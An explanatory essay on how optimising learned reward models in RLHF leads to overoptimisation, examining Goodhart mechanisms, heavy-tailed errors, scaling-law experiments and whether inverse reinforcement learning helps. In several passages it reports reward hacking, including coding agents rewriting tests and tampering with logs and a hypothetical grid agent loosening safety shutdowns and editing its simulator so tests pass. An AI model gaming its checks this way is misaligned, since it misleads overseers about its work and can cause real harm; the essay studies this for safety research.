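# Overoptimisation of learned reward models, and whether inverse reinforcement learning avoids it

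## What are reward models, demonstrations and inverse reinforcement learning?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Developers train it on human judgements of which answers are better, then fine-tune a language model to produce answers that score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI used it to make the first ChatGPT. Because a reward model only approximates what people want, too much optimisation against it can make the answers worse while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation or, more loosely, reward hacking.

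Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. Because it keeps comparing the language model's outputs with those examples, it may suffer less from overoptimisation. Whether it does depends a good deal on how each method uses its data and on who wrote the examples.

### Two kinds of human data

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Training on web text makes the model good at continuing documents, which is not quite the same as answering questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a model with only this training, which continues the question "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy. Developers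 then use two forms of human data to train the model to answer questions.

A demonstration is an answer that someone wrote to show the model what to do. A preference comparison is a judgement of which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and the answers usually come from the model. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, illustrate both with a student who wants to know how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration is a courteous reply with an apology and a new deadline. In the comparison, a rater prefers that reply to one that advises the student to say he was busy and let the professor deal with it.

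Comparisons usually take less effort to collect than demonstrations. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find it easier to compare answers than to write expert ones. Ranking several answers at once reduces the effort per comparison further. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had raters rank four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The two kinds of data also provide different information. A demonstration gives one acceptable answer but doesn't show how bad the alternatives are. A comparison does provide information about bad answers, but if both answers are poor, the rater's choice gives little idea of what a good one would look like.

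### RLHF, step by step

InstructGPT is still the clearest example, because later training methods mostly add stages to the one it used. OpenAI trained it from GPT-3 in three steps.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Raters wrote demonstrations for a dataset of about 13,000 prompts, and training raised the probability that the model gives to each token of the demonstrated answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. This step is imitation and uses no reward. Zeng and colleagues show that maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between the demonstrators' distribution over answers and the model's. (The KL divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is the average of log P/Q over draws from P. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.) Given unlimited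 data and a flexible enough model, SFT would produce a model that gives the same answers as the demonstrators, with the same frequencies. This is not always desirable. For example, Rafailov and colleagues point out that a model should know about a misconception that half of people believe, but should not assert it half of the time.

The second step fits the reward model. It usually starts as a copy of the SFT model, with the last layer replaced by one that produces a single number r(x, y) for prompt x and answer y. To get from scores to comparisons, it needs some account of how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

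P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. If the two rewards are equal, the rater is equally likely to choose either answer. A lead of one point gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance of being chosen, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. One can derive the formula by assuming that a rater perceives each answer's reward plus some random noise, drawn from a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, and picks the answer with the higher total. Zeng and colleagues take this derivation from the economics of choice. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

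This formula uses only differences in reward, so adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change any prediction. The absolute level of a reward therefore has no meaning until someone chooses a zero point. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the raters' demonstrations averaged zero.

In the InstructGPT work, raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from with 72% accuracy, and those of raters they had never seen with just under 70%. A reward model therefore predicted a rater's choices nearly as well as another rater would, but still got more than a quarter of the comparisons wrong. OpenAI used 6-billion-parameter reward models even to train the 175-billion-parameter policy, because training larger reward models could be unstable.

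In the third step the language model, now called the policy, answers fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no human labels attached), and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward. Reward is not the only term in the objective. The policy π maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the reference policy, normally the SFT model from the first step, and β is a number that the developers choose. The second term charges the policy for moving away from where it began. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for it: the reward model is accurate only on answers of roughly the kind it learned from, and without the charge the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

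This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, take each answer's probability under the reference policy, multiply it by exp(reward/β), and renormalise.

Lowering β shifts probability towards higher-scoring answers. Suppose the reference policy gives a plain answer 90% of the time and an elaborate one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores them 0 and 2. With β = 1, the elaborate answer's weight is 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74, against 0.9 for the plain one, so the elaborate answer has a probability of about 45% after renormalising. That probability rises to 86% at β = 0.5 and 99.7% at β = 0.25, while the KL divergence from the reference policy grows from 0.4 to 1.6 to 2.3 nats. The shift is the same whether the score is deserved or mistaken.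 If the reward model had overrated the elaborate answer by those two points, the error would multiply that answer's weight by about 7 at β = 1 and by nearly 3,000 at β = 0.25.

Nobody can compute the solution directly for a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Reinforcement learning algorithms approximate it instead. They sample an answer, score it, subtract β times the logarithm of π/π₀ for that answer, and adjust the policy to make answers with higher results more likely. OpenAI used one such algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation). Best-of-N is a cruder alternative that doesn't change the weights. It samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward.

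Raters preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The full pipeline also did better than SFT alone. Zeng and colleagues attribute this partly to the reward model, which lets the policy find good answers that no demonstration contains.

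Developers can in principle return to the second step of the pipeline, collect comparisons of the new policy's answers and refit the reward model. But Ouyang and colleagues report that most of their comparisons came from the SFT models, and only some from policies trained with reinforcement learning. If the reward model stays fixed while the policy changes, which is called a frozen reward, it ends up scoring answers unlike those the raters compared.

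### What inverse reinforcement learning does differently

In RLHF, the model is first trained on demonstrations, and the reward is learned from comparisons. IRL instead learns the reward from the demonstrations, by looking for one under which the demonstrated behaviour would be the best available. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, trace the appeal of learning from behaviour to tasks such as driving and acrobatic robotics, where showing what to do is far easier than writing a formula for doing it well. Answering helpfully as a chatbot is arguably another such task.

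In a typical procedure for a language model, the policy answers a batch of prompts, and a reward model, often a classifier called a discriminator, learns to score the demonstrations above the policy's answers. The policy then trains to raise its score, which pushes its answers towards the demonstrations, and the reward model refits on the new answers. Ideally, the loop ends when no reward of the permitted kind can separate the policy's answers from the demonstrations. The hope is that refitting avoids overoptimisation, because if the policy drifts into an odd style that happens to score well, the next refit includes examples of that style among the answers to score low.

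SFT and IRL both learn from demonstrations. SFT trains the policy to copy the demonstrators' text directly, without an explicit reward and without using the policy's own answers. IRL produces a separate scoring function, which developers can inspect or apply to new prompts, and it usually trains the policy on answers that the policy itself generated. Sun and van der Schaar treat both imitation learning and IRL as distribution matching, which means making the learner's behaviour statistically similar to the demonstrator's.

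Researchers don't all use the term IRL in the same way. Lambert describes fitting reward models to comparisons as closely related to IRL, since both aim at the highest level to recover a reward from human behaviour, but so different in practice that researchers often treat the two as separate fields. Sun and van der Schaar use the term broadly enough to include RLHF in their review. The narrower sense, in which the reward is learned from demonstrations, is the useful one for asking whether IRL avoids a problem that RLHF has.

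### Who writes the demonstrations

The theory of imitation usually assumes that the demonstrator is an expert whose behaviour is optimal or close to it. Zeng and colleagues also call the demonstrator the "expert policy", though they add that the expert is sometimes a large, well-trained language model. In practice, the people and machines called experts vary widely in quality.

About 40 contractors, whom OpenAI hired on Upwork and through ScaleAI, wrote the demonstrations for InstructGPT. They had passed a screening test for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and skill at spotting harmful output. Neither quality makes someone an expert on the subjects users ask about. Rater demonstrations like these are the work of conscientious people of ordinary skill, and some will be mediocre or wrong.

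Language models write many of the demonstrations now in use. Lambert recalls that human-written sets of as few as 10,000 examples were state of the art soon after ChatGPT appeared, and reports that large synthetic sets now work best on most tasks. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, begins with about a million examples, mostly written by models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Research on IRL has also moved toward synthetic demonstrations. Despite its title, *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) learns its reward from completions that the researchers generated with a frontier model. A good result with such data may not carry over to human raters, since one model presumably writes more uniformly than forty contractors do and makes different mistakes.

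OpenAI used one group of contractors to write the demonstrations, rank the answers and carry out the main evaluations. Switching from RLHF to IRL would change what these people do, but it need not bring in anyone better informed. The change could help or hurt. A rater who could never write a decent sonnet may still be able to pick the better of two, but a rater who believes something false is likely both to write it in a demonstration and to favour it in a comparison.

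### The intended objective, the proxy and the gold reward

The intended objective is what the developers and users actually want from the answers, and no training signal specifies it exactly. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their raters had not written the prompts, so they could misread what a user meant. OpenAI also had raters put helpfulness to the user first during training, but in the final evaluations it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which were what it really cared about. The comparisons therefore already differed from the developers' aims before anyone fitted a reward model to them.

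The proxy reward is the reward that training raises. In RLHF and IRL it is a learned score, but by 2026 much post-training also uses rewards that a program computes, for instance by running unit tests on code. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits these programmatic rewards with the recent progress of reasoning models. Policies can exploit them too, because code may pass the available tests and still fail on inputs the tests don't cover, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out.

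Measuring overoptimisation requires something to compare the proxy with, and asking people about every answer at every stage of training would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, an approach that most later work has copied. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They could then optimise a policy against a proxy and measure the policy's gold score at any point, at almost no cost. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same method with a newer gold model of 70 billion parameters and newer proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

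The gold reward is still a stand-in for human judgement. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the labels always favour the answer that the gold model scores higher, so they contain none of the disagreement found among real raters. Aouad and colleagues also run a version with random noise in the labels. More importantly, the gold model is itself a reward model trained on human judgements, and may reproduce the raters' errors. When the gold score falls while the proxy score rises, the policy has clearly exploited the difference between the two models. A rising gold score is weaker evidence of real improvement, because the policy may be exploiting an error that both models share.

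## Why does optimising a learned reward eventually make answers worse?

A reward model can score nearly all of a policy's current answers correctly, and training the policy to raise that score can still make its answers much worse. An invented example with three kinds of answer shows how. In the example, "true reward" means an exact measure of the intended objective, which nobody has in practice.

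| Kind of answer | Probability under the reference policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary | 0.899 | 0 | 0 |
| B, good | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| C, exploiting | 0.001 | −2 | 2 |

The reward model is wrong only about C answers, which make up one in a thousand of the reference policy's answers. Only about two in a thousand random pairs of the policy's answers would compare a C answer with another kind, so the mistake would hardly affect the reward model's measured accuracy. Over the reference policy's answers, the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.91.

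The best KL-penalised policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(s × proxy reward), where s = 1/β is the strength of optimisation, and then renormalises. At s = 4, A answers keep their weight of 0.899, B answers get 0.1 × e⁴ ≈ 5.46, and C answers get 0.001 × e⁸ ≈ 2.98. The weights add up to 9.34. The mean true reward is therefore (5.46 × 1 − 2.98 × 2) / 9.34 ≈ −0.05, and the mean proxy reward is (5.46 × 1 + 2.98 × 2) / 9.34 ≈ 1.22. The same calculation for other strengths gives:

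| Strength s | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Mean true reward | Mean proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 76% | 23% | 0.6% | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 53% | 44% | 3% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 27% | 61% | 12% | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 10% | 58% | 32% | −0.05 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 2% | 39% | 58% | −0.77 | 1.56 |

At first the policy mostly replaces ordinary answers with good ones, because good answers (B) start out a hundred times more common than exploiting ones (C). But each extra unit of s multiplies the weight of C by about 7.4 and the weight of B by only 2.7, so C overtakes B at about s = 4.6. In the limit, every answer is a C answer, with a true reward of −2. Best-of-N has the same problem. In this example, the mean true reward rises from 0.63 at N = 10 to 0.87 at N = 30, then falls to 0.71 at N = 100. It is −0.90 at N = 1,000, because the sample probably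 contains a C answer, which is selected because it has the highest learned reward.

The example assumes that some bad answers get high scores. It is harder to say whether real reward models make this kind of error, and why.

Researchers usually call this Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people start using them "for control purposes". *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of artificial agents, lists four mechanisms behind the law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had distinguished these a year earlier. Some of the mechanisms only make the true gain smaller than the gain measured by the proxy, while others can make the answers worse.

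### Noise alone causes a shortfall

Write U for the proxy reward, V for the true reward and X for the error, so that U = V + X. In regressional Goodhart the error is noise that has nothing to do with V. An answer with an exceptionally high U probably has both a high V and a lucky X, so selecting on U selects partly for luck. When V and X are independent and both follow normal distributions, Gao and colleagues show that

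E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[X]) × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

The left side is the average true reward of answers whose proxy reward is u. The fraction on the right is V's share of the total variance, which is also the share of any gain in proxy reward that is, on average, a gain in true reward. If V has a variance of 3 and X a variance of 1, answers that score 4 points above average are on average 3 points better, and answers that score 8 points above average are 6 points better. A quarter of the apparent gain is error, but the true reward keeps rising with the proxy reward.

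This doesn't depend on the normal distribution. The best KL-penalised policy reweights answers by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). If V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V. The true rewards of the policy's answers then have the same distribution as if the developers had optimised V itself with the same β, and their mean can only rise as β falls. But the policy also shifts towards answers with high X, which adds to the KL divergence without improving the answers, so a given amount of divergence produces less improvement than it would with a perfect reward.

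The argument works only if the average of exp(X/β) is finite, which rules out heavy-tailed errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, and light-tailed otherwise. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) states the general result that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then V also grows without limit as β goes to zero.

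It also needs independence, and weaker conditions that sound sufficient often aren't. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. V follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for answers with V below −1 or above 1, but for the middling answers in between it has normal noise with a variance of 4. Working this through, the average V is 0.74 among answers with a proxy reward of at least 1, 0.57 among those with at least 2, and 0.34 among those with at least 3. Excellent answers are rarer than middling answers with lucky errors, so raising the threshold mostly lets in the lucky ones. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit for ever higher thresholds at 0. With these numbers it is actually 1, the top of the noisy range, but either way V stops growing.)

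The three-answer example violates independence more severely. Its errors are 0 for A, 0 for B and 4 for C, so all the error falls on the worst answer.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) reach the more reassuring conclusion that dependence between the goal and the error doesn't change the nature of the effect when both are light-tailed. If the effect means the change in average quality, the counterexample shows that this can't be true of every kind of dependence. It presumably holds for milder kinds, or for a different measure of the effect.

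### Answers unlike the training data

In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold reward eventually fell, which independent, light-tailed noise can't explain. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes the policy out of the range where the proxy and the goal are correlated. Suppose that longer answers were always better among those the raters compared. The reward model learns to reward length, and keeps doing so at lengths where further text adds nothing. Gao and colleagues mention seeing optimised policies write very long answers even when people would have preferred a short one.

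*Embedded Agency* likens regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. A statistician who knows the size of the noise can correct for regressional Goodhart by discounting high scores. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the data come from the range where the proxy still works. In the three-answer example, only about twenty of 10,000 comparisons between the reference policy's answers would include a C answer.

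A reward model presumably underrates some unfamiliar answers and overrates others. Optimisation steers the policy away from the underrated ones, so it turns up mostly overrated answers. Whether these are also worse than the answers they replace depends on what is lost in raising the score. An early theoretical paper by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which Gao and colleagues liken to their own setting, studies a proxy that leaves out some of the features people care about. Under certain conditions, optimising this proxy drives the true reward down without limit. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes those conditions: each feature adds less value as it increases, and increasing it further means giving up more of the others. A chatbot's answer plausibly involves similar trade-offs. For example, readers have limited patience, so padding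 that earns reward makes the useful part harder to find.

Causal Goodhart also involves features like length, but in this case the feature never improved answers. Suppose informative answers tend to be long, and raters reward the information. Length then predicts their choices, so the reward model may learn to reward length itself. A policy can raise its score by writing longer answers that are no more informative. Gao and colleagues expect this to look much like regressional Goodhart in experiments, because the optimisation is wasted but does no direct harm. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) list other features of this kind, including politeness, formatting, an authoritative tone and agreement with the user. They argue that a policy picks these up readily because they are easier to produce than better reasoning. Some of these features can do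 direct harm, though, since an answer that agrees with a user's mistake is worse than one that corrects it.

In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and warned that their measurements might not extrapolate to models that could. Wang and colleagues have since listed rewriting tests and interfering with logs among the exploits found in coding agents and other tool-using systems.

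### Errors that the raters made

A reward model can also fail by accurately reproducing raters' mistaken judgements. Gao and colleagues describe this as a second source of overoptimisation, which their experiments could not capture because the gold model's labels were correct by definition. They cite a simulated robot hand trained from human feedback. People judged the hand by what they could see, and the reward model learned their judgements, so the hand learned to look as though it was grasping a ball without grasping it.

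In the three-answer example, the proxy reward of 2 for C answers might come from either source. If it is a bad extrapolation, comparisons that include C answers would correct it. But C answers might instead be confident, well-written and false, and raters who can't check them might prefer them to good answers 73% of the time, which is the rate that a one-point lead implies under the Bradley–Terry model. More comparisons from the same raters would then only confirm the score of 2, and a larger reward model would fit it better, so the table of results wouldn't change.

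Replacing the raters with a language model doesn't remove the problem. Wang and colleagues point out that a reward learned from an AI judge inherits the judge's errors, which the policy then learns to exploit. How often human raters make such errors, and how those errors affect demonstrations, are empirical questions for later.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The KL-divergence penalty is meant to keep the policy among answers that the reward model scores reliably. Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty can fail completely if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed. Their proof is constructive, and a hypothetical example illustrates it.

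Suppose that under the reference policy the chance of a proxy reward above x is 1/x³, for x above 1. A policy that behaves like the reference policy 99% of the time and otherwise gives an answer scoring above 1,000 raises the mean proxy reward by more than 10. Such answers have a reference probability of one in a billion, so the KL divergence is roughly 0.01 × log(0.01 / 10⁻⁹), or about 0.16 nats. If the policy instead gives one answer in 100,000 that scores above a million, the mean proxy reward still rises by more than 10, but the KL divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats. Making the high-scoring answers still rarer and more extreme can achieve any mean proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. With a light tail such as e⁻ˣ, both policies would have a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

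Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward V is light-tailed, then as a policy's KL divergence from the reference policy goes to zero, its mean true reward approaches, at best, the reference policy's. They call the combination of unlimited proxy reward and no gain in true reward "catastrophic Goodhart".

The proof requires the proxy reward to have a heavy tail and a finite mean under the reference policy. It also requires that each step only adds a token to the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text, as in ordinary RLHF. It doesn't require the errors to be independent of V. However, the proof shows only that such policies exist, and reinforcement learning may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a fixed β, the reward and the divergence will more likely both grow, possibly with real improvement. They consider catastrophic Goodhart more likely when developers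 cap the divergence or adjust β to hold it near a target. At a given divergence, a policy that already gets a lot of proxy reward from exploits gains more by making them more extreme than by maintaining the quality of its other answers.

Tails also matter for a cruder kind of optimisation, which accepts any answer scoring above a threshold. If V and X are independent and X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, the average V of the accepted answers returns to the average over all answers as the threshold rises. This happens because a very high score nearly always comes from one very large error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports a related result that, if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, a higher proxy value goes with a lower true value among the top-scoring options. With normally distributed errors, it finds only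 a very weak form of Goodhart's law.

Papers on this subject use "catastrophe" and "catastrophic" in different senses. Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophe" to mean that the true value returns to its starting point, while *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises a scheme in which "catastrophic" means that the expected true value falls without limit. That scheme also calls optimisation benign if the goal has the heavier tail, weakly Goodhart if further optimisation becomes useless, and strongly Goodhart if it does harm.

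Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores from two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and the 7-billion-parameter Starling, have heavy tails. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The OpenAssistant scores on random text and the Starling scores on Llama's text looked approximately normal, and so light-tailed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random text were heavy-tailed.

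They then searched for extreme scores directly, using an algorithm designed to find text that breaks a model's safeguards. The best sequence it found raised Starling's score from an average of 0.33 to 2.24, but Llama would almost never write it. Giving this answer 1% of the time would raise a policy's mean reward by only about 0.02 but put its KL divergence from Llama above 13 nats, so an exploit this improbable is no use under a KL penalty.

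This is decent evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, but it is limited. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. A light-tailed proxy suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't prove it, since a heavy-tailed error could in principle cancel out a heavy-tailed true reward. Other kinds of reward may also behave differently, and Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent rewarded by its profits, which are known to be heavy-tailed. Clipping the reward would remove the tail, but then the agent would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

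Heavy tails are therefore probably not the usual reason answers get worse under RLHF. Kwa and colleagues themselves suggest that the decline Gao and colleagues measured comes from dependence between the error and the true reward, with high-error answers tending to have features that people dislike. But they allow that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

### How rarely a proxy is completely safe

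An imperfect proxy would be harmless if raising it never lowered the true reward. Skalse and colleagues made this idea precise. They call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. A constant reward is trivially unhackable, because it gives every policy the same score, but it is useless for training.

Their main theorem applies to every environment with finitely many states and actions. If a policy may choose its actions with any probabilities, two non-constant reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically.

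A policy's expected reward is a weighted average of the rewards of its possible answers, and the policy can vary the weights freely. Suppose a plain, a good and an excellent answer have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and a reward model scores them 0, 2 and 3. It ranks the answers correctly. But a policy that always gives the good answer has an expected score (its proxy reward) of 2 and a true reward of 1, while one that gives the plain and the excellent answer half the time each gets 1.5 on both. Moving from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. To rule this out, the reward model would have to get the relative sizes of the gaps between the answers' rewards exactly right. This is still true if we consider only policies close to the proxy's optimum, or only nearly deterministic ones.

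If there are only finitely many policies to choose from, useful unhackable proxies always exist, but even in simple cases a small change to a proxy can make it hackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that may clean any of three equally valuable rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both of the other rooms.

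This standard is arguably too demanding, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice, because the definition counts every disagreement between the proxy and the true reward. That includes cases where an elaborate policy has a high true reward but a low proxy reward, and training on the proxy would probably never find such a policy. The theorem also applies whatever the source of the reward. Skalse and colleagues explicitly include rewards learned by IRL, and conclude that learned rewards are better viewed as aids to training a policy than as specifications to maximise.

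*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, uses a less strict definition. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under the reference policy, and calls one hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. The three-answer proxy is hackable by this definition too. Its correlation with the true reward is 0.91, but the policy that maximises it has a true reward of −2, compared with 0.10 for the reference policy.

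According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), this can happen however small the reward model's error is. For any amount of misspecification, one can construct a catastrophic proxy that differs from the true values only in a tiny region around the worst possible outcome. The paper also notes that this proxy isn't a natural one, and that the theorem doesn't indicate how likely training is to produce anything like it. I invented the C answers in a similar way, by placing an error where it would do the most harm.

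### Very large outcome spaces

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to identify when harm is likely rather than just possible. They consider an agent whose reward depends only on the outcome it causes, and ask how much information about people's preferences the reward must contain for the agent to be safe.

They define a catastrophe as a result worse than some threshold between two cases. In the first, a humanoid robot with a random, untrained policy falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little damage. In the second, a superintelligent robot maximises a random reward function and would rearrange the world to suit it, probably with terrible results for people. Because the threshold is below the result of the random policy, it takes competence to cause a catastrophe.

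There is a proven lower bound on the information that a safe proxy must contain, and it is the product of two factors. One grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. The other is 1/p, where p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The second factor arises because the designer must specify the reward without knowing which outcomes will be achievable, so it must cover many alternatives.

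Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward counts outages and passed simulation tests. The agent loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could patch either exploit after discovering it, but could not list every exploit in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome of such a system might take terabytes, and that a safe reward would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

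The size of the bound depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. Suppose the threshold for catastrophe is 0.5 on a scale where doing well scores 1, and maximising a random reward scores about 0.001. The first factor is then only about 4 bits, so even if p is one in a billion, the bound is 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is far less than billions of terabytes, but still far more than preference data provide, since a comparison conveys at most one bit and Gao and colleagues used 100,000 of them.

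The assumptions also don't closely match RLHF for a chatbot. The basic theorem treats the rewards of different outcomes as independent, so the agent can't learn about one outcome from another, whereas a reward model is useful because it generalises. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within clusters of similar outcomes and none between them. Marklund and colleagues argue that this needn't make the bound much smaller, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. They also assume that the agent exactly maximises its reward, which no current training method achieves. The argument seems more worrying for capable agents that act over long periods than for a model that answers one question at a time.

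However, optimising less can give better answers. Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, however few bits the designer can convey, some proxy and strength of optimisation together do better than an uninformed policy. In the three-answer example, the true reward peaks at about 0.41, near s = 2.5, even though maximising the proxy gives a very bad result. The peak is hard to find from the proxy reward, which keeps rising smoothly past it.

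All of these bounds apply to a reward that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could do better by updating its reward as it acts, using feedback on what it does. They leave open when this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

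## How large is the effect, and what does it depend on?

The most direct evidence comes from human judgements. In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. To test how hard they could optimise against an early version of their reward model, they trained policies with different KL penalties and asked raters to compare each policy's summaries with those written by the posts' authors. Light optimisation made raters choose the policy's summaries more often, but with further optimisation they chose them less often, although the reward model predicted a continued rise. Among the most heavily optimised policies, those with higher reward model scores wrote summaries that people liked less.

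So overoptimisation isn't an artefact of replacing people with a gold reward model. But this test gives one curve for one reward model, and finding out what moves the peak takes dozens. Gao and colleagues could measure that many because they used a gold model instead of human raters.

### The shape of the curve

Gao and colleagues began with a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model fine-tuned on the InstructGPT demonstrations. They optimised it against each proxy with best-of-N, for N up to 60,000, and separately with PPO without a KL penalty. They scaled gold reward so that 0 is the starting policy's average and each unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores.

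They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N, this depends only on N. Take an answer that scores higher than a fraction u of the starting policy's answers. Best-of-N returns it N × u^(N−1) times as often as the starting policy does, because it can come from any of the N draws and the other N − 1 must all score lower. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio, log N + (N − 1) log u, over the answers that best-of-N returns. For those answers log u averages −1/N, so

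KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

This comes to 1.4 nats at N = 10, 5.9 at N = 1,000 and 10.0 at N = 60,000. (If some answers tie, the true divergence is smaller.)

Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward R is a simple function of d, the square root of the KL divergence:

- for best-of-N, R = d(α − βd);
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d).

Here α and β are constants fitted to each proxy, and this β is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty. Roughly, α describes how quickly optimisation improves the answers at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors then lower the gold reward.

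In the best-of-N formula the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β, with a height of α²/4β. (One of the paper's captions mislabels this distance as the maximum score.) The gold reward returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The table below applies the formula to two invented proxies, both with α = 1.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward, β = 0.2 | Gold reward, β = 0.4 |
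|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 0.07 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

The size of the effect depends heavily on the quality of the proxy. With β = 0.2, the peak is near N = 1,400, and the decline after it is so gentle that a developer might not notice. With β = 0.4, the peak is half as high and comes at about N = 12. A developer who used that proxy to choose among 60,000 answers would get one much worse than a single random answer.

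The reinforcement learning formula peaks where log d = α/β − 1, at a height of β times d. It declines more gradually, and the gold reward returns to zero when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The formula can't be right for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and say the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

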